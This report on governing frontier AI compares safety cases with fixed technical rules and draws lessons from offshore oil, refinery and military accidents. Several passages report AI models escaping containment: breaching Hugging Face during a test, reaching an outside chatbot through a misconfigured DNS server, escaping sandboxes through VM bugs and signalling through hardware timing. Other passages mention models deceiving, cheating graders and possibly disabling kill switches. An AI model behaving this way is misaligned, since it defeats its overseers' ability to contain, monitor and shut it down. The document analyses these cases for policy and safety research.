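# Alternatives and Complements to Safety Cases for Governing Frontier AI

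## What a safety case is and what its alternatives must do

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a stated context. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have written safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to apply the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The few companies that train such models are known as frontier developers.

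A future model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or could act in ways that its developer cannot control. Someone therefore has to decide, for each model, whether to continue training it, whether to let staff use it and whether to release it. A safety case is one way to prepare for that decision, and governments have others. They can require every developer to use a particular test or safeguard, impose duties once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, compel developers to publish what they know, or forbid release until a regulator approves it. They can also rely on certificates and outside verifiers, or leave courts and insurers to put a price on harm. Some of these tools could replace safety cases, and others work better alongside them.

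### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, gives the fullest early account of safety cases for AI. It divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the top claim, which states what "safe enough" means for the system. Arguments break the top claim into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence, such as test results or expert reports, supports the smallest claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, namely who can use the system, how they access it, and which safeguards are switched on.

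The developer normally writes the case. A reviewer, inside or outside the company, then looks for weak steps, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator accepts or rejects it. A single body, such as a regulator, can both review the case and rule on it.

A safety case explains why a set of test results, taken together, shows that the risk is acceptable. Test results or a completed checklist are not enough without that explanation. Buhl and colleagues similarly distinguish a safety case from a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks across all its models. A developer might show that a model stays below every danger level in its framework, but to make a safety case, it must also show that the levels are in the right place.

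### A worked example

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case a developer could use to claim that a new model is safe enough to release through an interface, meaning that outsiders can send it requests over the internet but never receive a copy.

The developer first makes the claim precise. In the sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer then sets the scope, in which anyone with a free account can use the model and an automated assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. Because users get more out of a model as they learn to prompt it and connect it to other software, the developer allows for a year of such improvement and for some further training. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

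The main argument, which researchers call an inability argument, is that the model could not cause harm on that scale even if it tried. It depends on two sub-claims, that the developer has identified every dangerous ability that matters and drawn a red line for each, and that the model is below every red line. For example, one red line might be giving an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. To show that the model falls short of it, the developer could offer an evaluation report with the method, scores and code, so that a reviewer can rerun the tests. The developer could also offer a report by outside red-teamers, specialists who tried to extract such help from the model and failed.

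A reviewer can challenge this at several points. The test questions may have been too easy to reveal anything, or the red-teamers may have had only a week. If the developer's list omits a route to mass harm, the top claim fails even if both pieces of evidence are sound. The figure of one in ten million is the hardest part to defend. No test can observe an event that rare, so the figure rests entirely on the reasoning from "the model failed these tasks" to "a catastrophe is this unlikely". Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like this would be sound, even for near-term systems.

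The example also will not apply for long. Once a model crosses a red line, the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and must argue instead that safeguards hold or that the model will not use the ability to do catastrophic harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to establish either reliably.

### Who has to prove what

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince the reviewer otherwise. Any gap in the argument counts against the developer. Under a rule that requires a specific test, by contrast, a developer complies by running the test, and anyone who thinks the model is dangerous must show what the rule missed.

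Buhl and colleagues give several reasons for asking developers to make safety cases. Writing the argument out exposes its weak steps. Developers can choose methods that suit a particular system, so the approach does not become outdated as the technology changes. Safety cases also draw on developers' own expertise and resources, which is the most important reason when comparing them with other mechanisms. The developer has the training records, the unreleased versions of the model and the staff who built the safeguards. To write a good fixed rule, an official needs to know in advance which safeguard will work. For frontier models, a few companies hold most of that knowledge, where it exists at all, and it changes with each generation of models.

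The main difficulty with safety cases is that the developer knows most about the system but also has the most to gain from approval, and can leave out evidence that a reviewer would not think to ask for. Critics in older industries have long complained that safety cases give false assurance, because they are hard to write well and their flaws are hard to spot. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe that they do. They also warn that developers and regulators have yet to build the capacity to review such cases for AI. Without that capacity, reviewers cannot hold developers to the burden of proof.

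Specialists in the older industries raise a different objection. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, contend that AI researchers borrowed the name and left out much of the practice. In aerospace or nuclear engineering, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the operator retires the system. AI developers mostly begin theirs when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong. In the paper's comparison, an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and the fact that it didn't crash in tests is only part of the argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan also warn of "paper safety", a document written to confirm a decision the company has already made.

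This criticism does not defeat the method, which Feakins and colleagues want to repair. It does show that "safety case" can refer to two rather different duties, one that lasts for the system's whole life and one that is met by a memorandum just before release.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's safety cases

In July 2026 the gap between those two duties became a practical problem. During an internal test of hacking ability, models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed the escape on 21 July, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarizes the company's August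 report, in which OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plan to release. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The incident reopened the debate about what developers should have to prove, and when. David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and cited the incident in an essay of 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he asked AI companies to adopt layered protections like those of nuclear plants and busy airports, and doubted that new laws alone would be enough.

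A safety case written for release would not have covered any of this, because nobody was releasing the model. The incident also weakens the argument from superior knowledge. OpenAI knew more about its systems than any regulator could, but it concluded only after the incident that isolating a highly capable model is not enough to contain it. Developers may therefore lack the knowledge to write a sound case, even if they know more than anyone else.

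OpenAI's response moved the argument to an earlier stage, training. On 28 September it published a set of early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In that kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the model learns to repeat what scored well. The model can also learn to cheat the grader, which is one of the things the guidelines are meant to prevent. They call for reviews of the training data, tamper-proof records of what the models did, and live monitoring that can pause a run before harm occurs, as The Indian Express reported.

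In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) picked out two organisational measures, a step for recording dissent before a run and a requirement that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist all approve it. He thought the full list was far ahead of current practice but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because a list of known risks omits the ones nobody has thought of.

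OpenAI claims less than the title of its guidelines might suggest. It describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that the complexity of new models makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and exclude both the use of models by OpenAI's staff and their release to the public. On Buhl and colleagues' definition, the guidelines mostly provide material for a safety case. They describe good practice during training, but a safety case would also have to argue that a particular run that follows them is safe enough.

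By November the company was describing safety cases as something it already used. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, lists them among its new processes and requires a model to pass a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders. This is closer to the lifelong practice that Feakins and colleagues have in mind, although the company has published far more about its safeguards than about the arguments that connect them to an acceptable level of risk.

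One figure from that account shows why the connecting argument matters. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞. That is good evidence that a stop order works, but weaker evidence that staff can end a dangerous run in time, which is the claim a reviewer would care about. In another incident, on 20 September, a model in training contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. A proper safety case would need evidence on every step from detection to shutdown, including how long people take to decide.

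All of this is company practice, and the judges OpenAI names are its own. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The November account keeps the advisory group and the board committee, but says only that the group "may" review a given determination.

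Outsiders have a limited role. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work it says complements its safety cases. One of them, Transluce, will receive safety-case documents. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, an omission Mowshowitz objected to in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

No regulator in this chain has the power to accept or reject a case, and OpenAI has argued against giving one that power in the United States. Its proposal for a federal law, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would direct the government's AI testing centre to evaluate the most capable models and recommend changes, but "not to approve or block deployments". The company's leaders have since gone somewhat further, proposing that every developer should have to prove its safeguards adequate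 each time its models are about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December. This would make the burden of proof part of a standard shared by competing companies. The proposal does not specify who would enforce it or what governments would do.

### Four questions for every mechanism

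A safety case provides very different oversight depending on whether a regulator or the company itself judges it. Asking the same four questions of safety cases and their alternatives makes them easier to compare.

1. Who sets the standard? Somebody has to say what counts as safe enough. It could be a legislature, a regulator, a standards body, an insurer, a court after the event, or the developer. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch the standard is a number. OpenAI's guidelines contain many practices and, so far, no agreed level of acceptable risk for a reviewer to apply.

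2. Who checks, and what can they see? A checker who depends on the developer for both access and information may miss what the developer missed. Skill matters as much as independence, because a regulator with full access and no specialists cannot judge an argument about a model's inner workings.

3. When does the check happen? It can come before training, during it, before release or after harm. The models in the July incident were still inside the company, so a check tied to release would have come too late. A check before training comes early enough, but at that point there is no finished model to test.

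4. What follows from failure? The word covers two events. A developer can fail to meet the standard, and a model that met the standard can still cause harm. Refusing a licence deals with the first, while liability and insurance deal mainly with the second. Under OpenAI's present practice the consequences are the ones the company imposes on itself. They can be serious: it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and it cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception than in its predecessor. The board's safety committee can in principle halt a release as well, though Not For Private Gain doubts how far that power reaches in practice. Each of those decisions was OpenAI's to take, and a developer under more commercial pressure could have decided otherwise.

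## Fixed technical requirements

A fixed technical requirement takes some of those decisions away from the developer. A legislature or regulator names a safeguard or test that every covered company must use. The company shows that the measure is in place, perhaps with a demonstration or test report, and an inspector confirms or rejects this. The inspector does not have to judge whether the model is safe enough, because whoever wrote the rule has already decided that the measure is worth having. This takes much less skill than reviewing a safety case, if the rule requires something an inspector can see.

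### Shutdown and the AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill with detailed requirements for being able to switch a model off. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. California's legislature had passed a similar requirement in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

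The bill directs the Department of Homeland Security to write the rules within 90 days of enactment and to revisit them every year. Under those rules, a covered company must be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down altogether. It must also report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The department has to consider both the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

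Coverage depends on two tests. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and a company that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

If a covered incident occurs, the department can order the company to use these controls, but must first consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it has obeyed. The department then checks by audit or inspection. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. Fines run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

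A covered incident can be sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, a model hiding its actions from a monitor, or a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exception complicates applying the bill to the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the models got out. It does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exception still applied. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, which would exclude the unreleased research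 model behind the breach. The text is less clear, since it defines the covered technology by computing cost alone.

An inspector can check a shutdown capability by asking for a drill. But the bill sets no time limit, so unless the department's rule sets one, a company that needs an hour would comply as fully as one that needs 35 seconds. A drill also tests shutdown only on a model that doesn't resist. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raised the objection that a capable model may know that people could switch it off, and may copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch. The bill addresses resistance mainly after it happens, by making it a reportable incident.

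The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair that month, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Weights, tests and logs

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Current law sets security requirements in general terms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's European and Californian duties, describes how the company ensures "adequate cybersecurity protection" for models covered by the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control. An inspector can check whether a company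 encrypts its weights, or how many employees can copy them. But whether the protection is adequate is a matter of judgement, and the company would have to argue for it much as it would in a safety case. A strict rule would therefore have to specify the encryption or the access limit.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, is the closest the United States has to a mandate for pre-release tests. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with American lawyers, the order directs agencies to create a classified benchmarking process. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could then give the government access to those models for 30 days before wider release. Classifying the questions prevents companies from training their models to pass the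 test, but developers may not know where the threshold lies, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is sensible.

OpenAI's proposal for measuring capability would base shared limits partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so nobody else can verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories would struggle to compare their scores and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. If a rule named this test, laboratories could easily satisfy it on paper, and their compliance would be hard to check.

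Logging is easier to inspect. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write guidelines on how to track AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision), verify who built them and monitor what they do. An inspector can easily confirm that a company keeps records of its agents, but it is harder to confirm that anyone acts on those records in time. OpenAI failed to act in time on 20 September.

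### "No live internet access" as a rule and as a claim

Isolating training environments is so far mostly a matter of company practice. In October OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now work with a stored copy of the web. This measure is simple enough to compare directly in both forms.

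If a legislature barred developers from giving frontier models live internet access during training, the rule would apply to companies that connect their models deliberately to teach them to browse. It would bind careless and careful developers equally, and nobody would first have to prove that the connection was dangerous.

A rule against live internet access during training would have done little about the two incidents that led OpenAI to adopt the measure. The July breach happened during an evaluation, so the rule would not have applied. The model that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September was training in an environment that OpenAI believed was cut off from the internet. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, it got out through a misconfigured DNS server, part of the system that translates website names into network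 addresses. An inspector who visited the day before would probably have found the environment compliant.

The rule is also hard to word. After July, OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and it says that complete isolation is not yet feasible. A strict reading of the rule would put OpenAI in breach, partly because of logging that another rule might require. A looser rule, against web browsing only, would leave those connections open. When OpenAI had AI agents attack them, the agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services" that gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Compliance would be easy to inspect. The main drawback is that every covered developer would lose training on the live web, including one whose model could do little harm.

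In a safety case, the developer would make the broader claim that the model cannot affect any computer outside the training cluster during this run. To support this claim, the developer would have to show that it has listed every remaining connection, that each carries only the traffic it should, that the boundary would contain a model of this ability if it tried to escape, and that staff would stop a breach before it did harm.

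OpenAI already has evidence for parts of this. It runs models in restricted software environments called sandboxes, uses virtual machines to separate them from the underlying computers, and puts a network perimeter around the whole cluster. It then had its strongest models try to break out, using hundreds of billions of tokens (fragments of text) in the attempts. Some models escaped their sandboxes through a series of bugs in the virtual machines. Others passed messages between supposedly isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. A yes-or-no check for an internet connection would have missed both problems, but a safety case reviewer could ask how the developer had dealt with them.

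A reviewer could also ask whether the attackers were good enough. OpenAI says that its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get around its security, but it acknowledges that future models may find unknown weaknesses. A model also improves during training, so a boundary that held against last month's models may not hold at the end of the run. A developer could also use a safety case to justify what the rule would forbid, for example by arguing that live access is safe because its monitoring is good, and a reviewer without specialist knowledge might accept that. In early September OpenAI could have written a sincere but mistaken safety case for its supposedly isolated environment. Safety cases are also expensive, since the developer pays for attacks and specialists, the reviewer needs its own specialists, and they may have to repeat much of the work for each new run.

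OpenAI plans to keep the restriction only until its safeguards improve enough. With a safety case, the developer could present new evidence and ask to lift the restriction, whereas a rule would need an exception or an amendment.

### Buhl and colleagues' comparison

The example illustrates a general comparison that Buhl and colleagues made in 2024, when nobody had much experience applying either approach to frontier AI. The table summarizes their comparison.

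| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Hard to write and update; developers have no reason to go beyond them | Developers choose methods that fit the system |
| Who must know what works | The regulator | The developer |
| Scrutiny by outsiders | Usually public, short and clear | Often long, technical and partly unpublished |
| Consistency | The same objective check for everyone | Depends on the regulator's judgement |
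| Loopholes | Gaps in the wording | A subjective review may pass a weak case |
| Capture by industry | Lobbyists can influence the drafting | Judgement leaves room for favours, and the regulator may rely on industry for its knowledge |
| Cost to developers | Usually lower, unless the rule requires useless work | Usually higher, with less legal certainty |
| Cost to regulators | High to write, low to check | Lower to set up, high to review |

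Flexibility was the main reason Buhl and colleagues preferred safety cases for frontier AI, and events in 2026 have mostly supported them. OpenAI tightened its containment twice between July and October. Congress works more slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A rule written in early July that simply required sandboxes would have mandated a safeguard that OpenAI now says nobody should rely on alone. A duty to be able to switch a model off should age much better, because it specifies a result and leaves the method open. How well a fixed requirement ages therefore depends mainly on how specific it is.

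Rules have a smaller advantage in outside scrutiny than the table suggests. Anyone can read the AI Kill Switch Act, but the bill exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from federal and state freedom-of-information laws, so the public might not know who complies. The benchmarks under the June executive order are classified, so outsiders cannot even read the test. The table's row on outside scrutiny is accurate for safety cases, since OpenAI has published little of the reasoning behind its own.

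Buhl and colleagues thought that loopholes could count against either fixed rules or safety cases. The clearest example so far is in a rule, the shutdown bill, which makes an exception for testing. But that gap is visible in the text, and Congress can close it with an amendment. A weak step in a safety case is much harder for outsiders to find if only the company has read the case.

They were also undecided about regulatory capture, and there is now some evidence of how industry influences rule-writing. Slaughter and May report that the June order would have given the government 90 days with a model before release, but the White House cut this to 30 to meet industry concerns. OpenAI has proposed common technical standards that would not automatically bring licensing or mandatory review before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier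 AI*. Companies can sincerely want such standards and still prefer the ones that suit them. There is no comparable evidence yet for safety cases.

The companies involved can afford the difference in cost. Buhl and colleagues expected a safety-case requirement to cover only a handful of well-funded developers. The regulator may be the weaker party. The shutdown bill gives Homeland Security 90 days to write binding rules but 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting a model down, so companies could have to comply three months before they get advice on how to do so.

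### A floor beneath the safety case

Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could mandate particular safeguards or write rules for the risks they understand best, and leave the rest to safety cases. They also describe how regulators could learn from safety cases at the frontier which practices work, then turn those practices into rules for later systems of similar ability. This year's list of leaky connections, for example, could become a standard check for any company that trains a model as capable as this year's.

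The best argument for such a floor is that a safety case can be persuasive and wrong. If both the developer and the reviewer overlook a danger, a working shutdown procedure may still limit the harm. Inspectors can also enforce a floor now, while regulators are still looking for people able to review safety cases. And a common floor puts cautious developers at less of a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says that it lost ground to competitors because of its autumn pause and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

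The usual objection to minimum requirements is that companies will do only what the list says, and officials will start to treat the list as proof of safety. A safety case partly addresses this, since the developer must still explain why the required measures are enough, but only if somebody with authority reads it. In the United States nobody does, so minimum requirements enacted today would in practice be a developer's only enforceable duties. That would still be more than developers face on containment now, though lawmakers should not expect a short list to produce the kind of testing that OpenAI did in October.

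Federal law can also turn a minimum standard into a maximum. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a broader oversight bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu says he would reject any bill that makes federal standards the maximum. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, but a week later she had not published the bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast.

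## How safety cases and fixed rules have compared in other industries

Older industries have used both safety cases and fixed rules for decades, so their accident records might show which works better. The closest thing to a direct comparison is offshore oil, where many of the same companies have worked under safety cases in the North Sea and under American rules in the Gulf of Mexico.

### Piper Alpha and the British regime

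In 1988 a gas line failed on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. The explosions killed 165 crew members and two rescuers, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the U.S. National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the British inquiry, concluded that detailed rules could not prevent such disasters on their own. Britain's 1992 regulations therefore required a safety case for each offshore installation. Peter Wilkinson, a former British regulator who helped develop the regime, points out that Cullen wanted both methods and that Britain kept some fixed rules alongside the safety cases.

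The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes how such a regime works. The government sets the goal of making the risk of a major accident "as low as reasonably practicable". The company identifies the major hazards, describes its controls for each, and argues that it meets the goal. Inspectors review the argument, usually before work begins, and either accept it or press for improvements. After acceptance, the company, not the regulator, remains responsible for safety, and inspectors hold the company to what it wrote.

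This takes skilled inspectors. New British recruits train for two years and can lose their jobs if they fail the assessments. Inspectors who deal directly with companies are assigned new ones every two or three years so that they don't get too comfortable with any of them. The regime also had the advantage of a familiar standard, since British courts had spent many years interpreting "reasonably practicable" in compensation cases, as Wilkinson notes.

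### American rules and Deepwater Horizon

American offshore rules dealt mainly with equipment. In 1990 the Marine Board, part of the National Research Council, warned the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, that this approach led companies to focus on compliance instead of looking for risks. The agency proposed a safety management programme in 1991, but the industry resisted and the programme became voluntary. In 2006 the agency published a study of 310 incidents, traced most of them to four areas that the programme covered, including hazard analysis and the condition of equipment, and proposed making those four areas mandatory. The Offshore Operators Committee, an industry group, criticised the proposal.

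On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people and injuring 17. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that federal rules contained no meaningful requirements for cementing such a well, and none for the pressure test that checks whether oil or gas can leak into it. Halliburton, the cementing contractor, had prepared cement that repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, but the job went ahead.

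BP's risk assessment for the Macondo well covered more likely problems, such as a stuck pipe, but left out a blowout. A competent reviewer of a safety case should catch an omission like that. However, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, did not follow their own policies on major hazards at Macondo. A better document might therefore not have changed what they did.

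The government made safety management programmes mandatory that October. In 2016 the Chemical Safety Board still thought the system was inadequate, because companies could complete every required activity without having to reduce the risk to any stated level. The Board wanted to add features of the safety-case approach to the American system, but warned against copying a foreign regime without allowing for differences in law and culture.

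### What the accident rates show

From 2004 to 2009, the offshore industry had more than four times as many deaths per hour worked in American waters as in European waters. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—2* puts the ratio at five using data from the drilling contractors' association, nearly four using data from the oil producers' association, and eight using data from a forum of regulators, which covered only 2007 to 2009. Because many of the same companies worked on both sides of the Atlantic, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill attributed the gap to differences in culture and regulation.

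It is much harder to say how much of the gap is due to safety cases. The regulators' figures for Europe combine Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, and Norway's system differs from Britain's. After Piper Alpha, Britain also moved offshore safety out of the department that promoted oil production. Workers' representatives have a formal role in British and Norwegian oversight that they lack in the American system.

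The countries also differed greatly in staffing, according to figures that Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who advised the Deepwater Horizon commission, gave in a mailing-list discussion (Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*). Norway had about 100 compliance staff for 105 installations, and Britain had about as many inspectors as rigs. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or nearly 60 installations per inspector. Almost any regulatory system would probably perform worse with so few inspectors.

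Death rates are also a poor guide to the risk of a large explosion, because they mostly reflect everyday accidents. Wilkinson makes this point about injury statistics, and BP's record illustrates it. BP reported that its injury and spill rates fell by about 75 percent in the decade after 1999, but an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005.

The official British series that Wilkinson cites starts only in the late 1990s, so it can't be used to compare Britain before and after the new regime of 1992. Such a comparison would avoid the differences between countries. The regime also did not eliminate the original hazard. In November 2003 a gas line ruptured on BP's Forties Alpha platform in the North Sea and flooded it with methane. The day was windy and nothing ignited the gas. BP admitted breaking the law by letting pipes corrode, and paid a fine of $290,000.

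### The Chevron refinery dispute

On 6 August 2012 a pipe failed at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, because of sulfidation corrosion, a known process that thins pipe walls. The resulting fire endangered 19 workers, and more than 15,000 residents sought medical attention, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015). According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2018), California's rules did not require a formal review of how equipment can deteriorate, and the team that analysed the unit's hazards missed the corrosion. Chevron could therefore skip the most relevant check and still comply on that point, whether or not it complied with other rules.

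The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate. Its staff argued that California should adopt a safety case regime for refineries, partly because of the number of accidents across the industry. They had tracked 125 significant refinery incidents in 2012 alone, according to the board's *CSB Investigation of Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014). The board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, complained that companies had "a default right to operate" and faced penalties only after an accident or other trouble, as EHS Today reported in *CSB Proposes Major Changes to California's Process Safety Management Regulations*. Under a safety case regime, a refinery would have to justify its controls in advance.

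On 15 January 2014 a divided board declined to accept the staff's report. Board member Beth Rosenberg said the aim was to make the report stronger, according to a newspaper account of the vote (Rogers 2014, *Richmond*). Moure-Eraso then made his case in the New York Times, arguing that Europe had about a third as many chemical accidents as the United States. Leveson replied on the mailing list that tying national accident rates to a method of regulation was "dicey at best". She pointed out that Britain had a good safety record a century before it had safety cases, and said that some American companies wanted safety cases to escape strict procedures and save money. Wilkinson denies that this was the motive in Britain, where safety cases were expensive and gave companies more responsibility.

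In November, the board unanimously approved a final version that kept the safety case recommendation (Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire* (2014)).

California strengthened its existing system instead of adopting a safety case regime. Its refinery rules, in force since 2017, require companies to review how corrosion and other processes could damage their equipment. The Chemical Safety Board had also asked the state to have technically competent officials review companies' hazard analyses and to require preventive inspections. In July 2021 it closed that recommendation as an "Acceptable Alternative Action" (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2021). The board also asked California to collect and publish safety indicators and use them to direct inspections, and it closed that recommendation as satisfied in March 2026 (Messer, 2026, in *Board Action Report*).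 These decisions do not establish whether refineries have become safer.

### The Nimrod safety case

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Contractors had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in 2004 and 2005. It consisted of a great deal of paper calling the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not", in the words of Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official review.

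The case missed obvious risks. The people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, paid too little attention to its age and got too little input from those who operated it. Auditors checked only whether the process had gone as planned. Some of these faults could equally occur under fixed rules, where an inspector may also check the paperwork and miss the danger. Assuming safety is a particular problem for safety cases, because the writer's job is to argue for a conclusion the client wants.

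Haddon-Cave proposed renaming the documents "risk cases". The Ministry of Defence later considered risk cases and rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues.

Wilkinson thinks critics give too much weight to the Nimrod accident, which he regards as an example of a seriously flawed safety case regime. He is right that a single accident can't settle the question. But if supporters say that every failed safety case was badly done, no accident could ever count against the method. A fairer test is how often real organisations produce bad safety cases, and nobody has good figures on that.

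### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, made the best-known argument against relying on safety cases, and she summarized it in the 2014 discussion. Her first objection is confirmation bias. People who write a safety case look for reasons to think the system is safe, and reviewers who follow their argument can do the same.

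Her second objection is that regulators would need to understand any kind of argument a company might choose. She describes a European regulator who accepted companies' probability calculations because their systems were too complex for his staff to understand in detail. When she asked how he could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer. She also doubts that the United States would ever hire enough specialists to review safety cases properly.

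Finally, she objects that supporters have not shown that safety cases work better. She notes that some of the industries with the best records rely on prescribed procedures. Her favourite example is SUBSAFE, the U.S. Navy's submarine safety programme. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost about one submarine every three years outside combat. After USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy set up SUBSAFE within 54 days. The programme requires certified designs, materials and construction, and regular audits throughout a submarine's life. When the Deepwater Horizon commission reported in 2011, the Navy had not lost any certified submarines.

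Wilkinson replies that the Navy has only a few types of submarine, which makes detailed rules practical. Offshore installations belong to many companies, and most have their own design. The division between industries is also less clear than Leveson suggests. Civil aviation certifies aircraft under set procedures, but it has long used safety cases for parts of its operations, as *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) explains.

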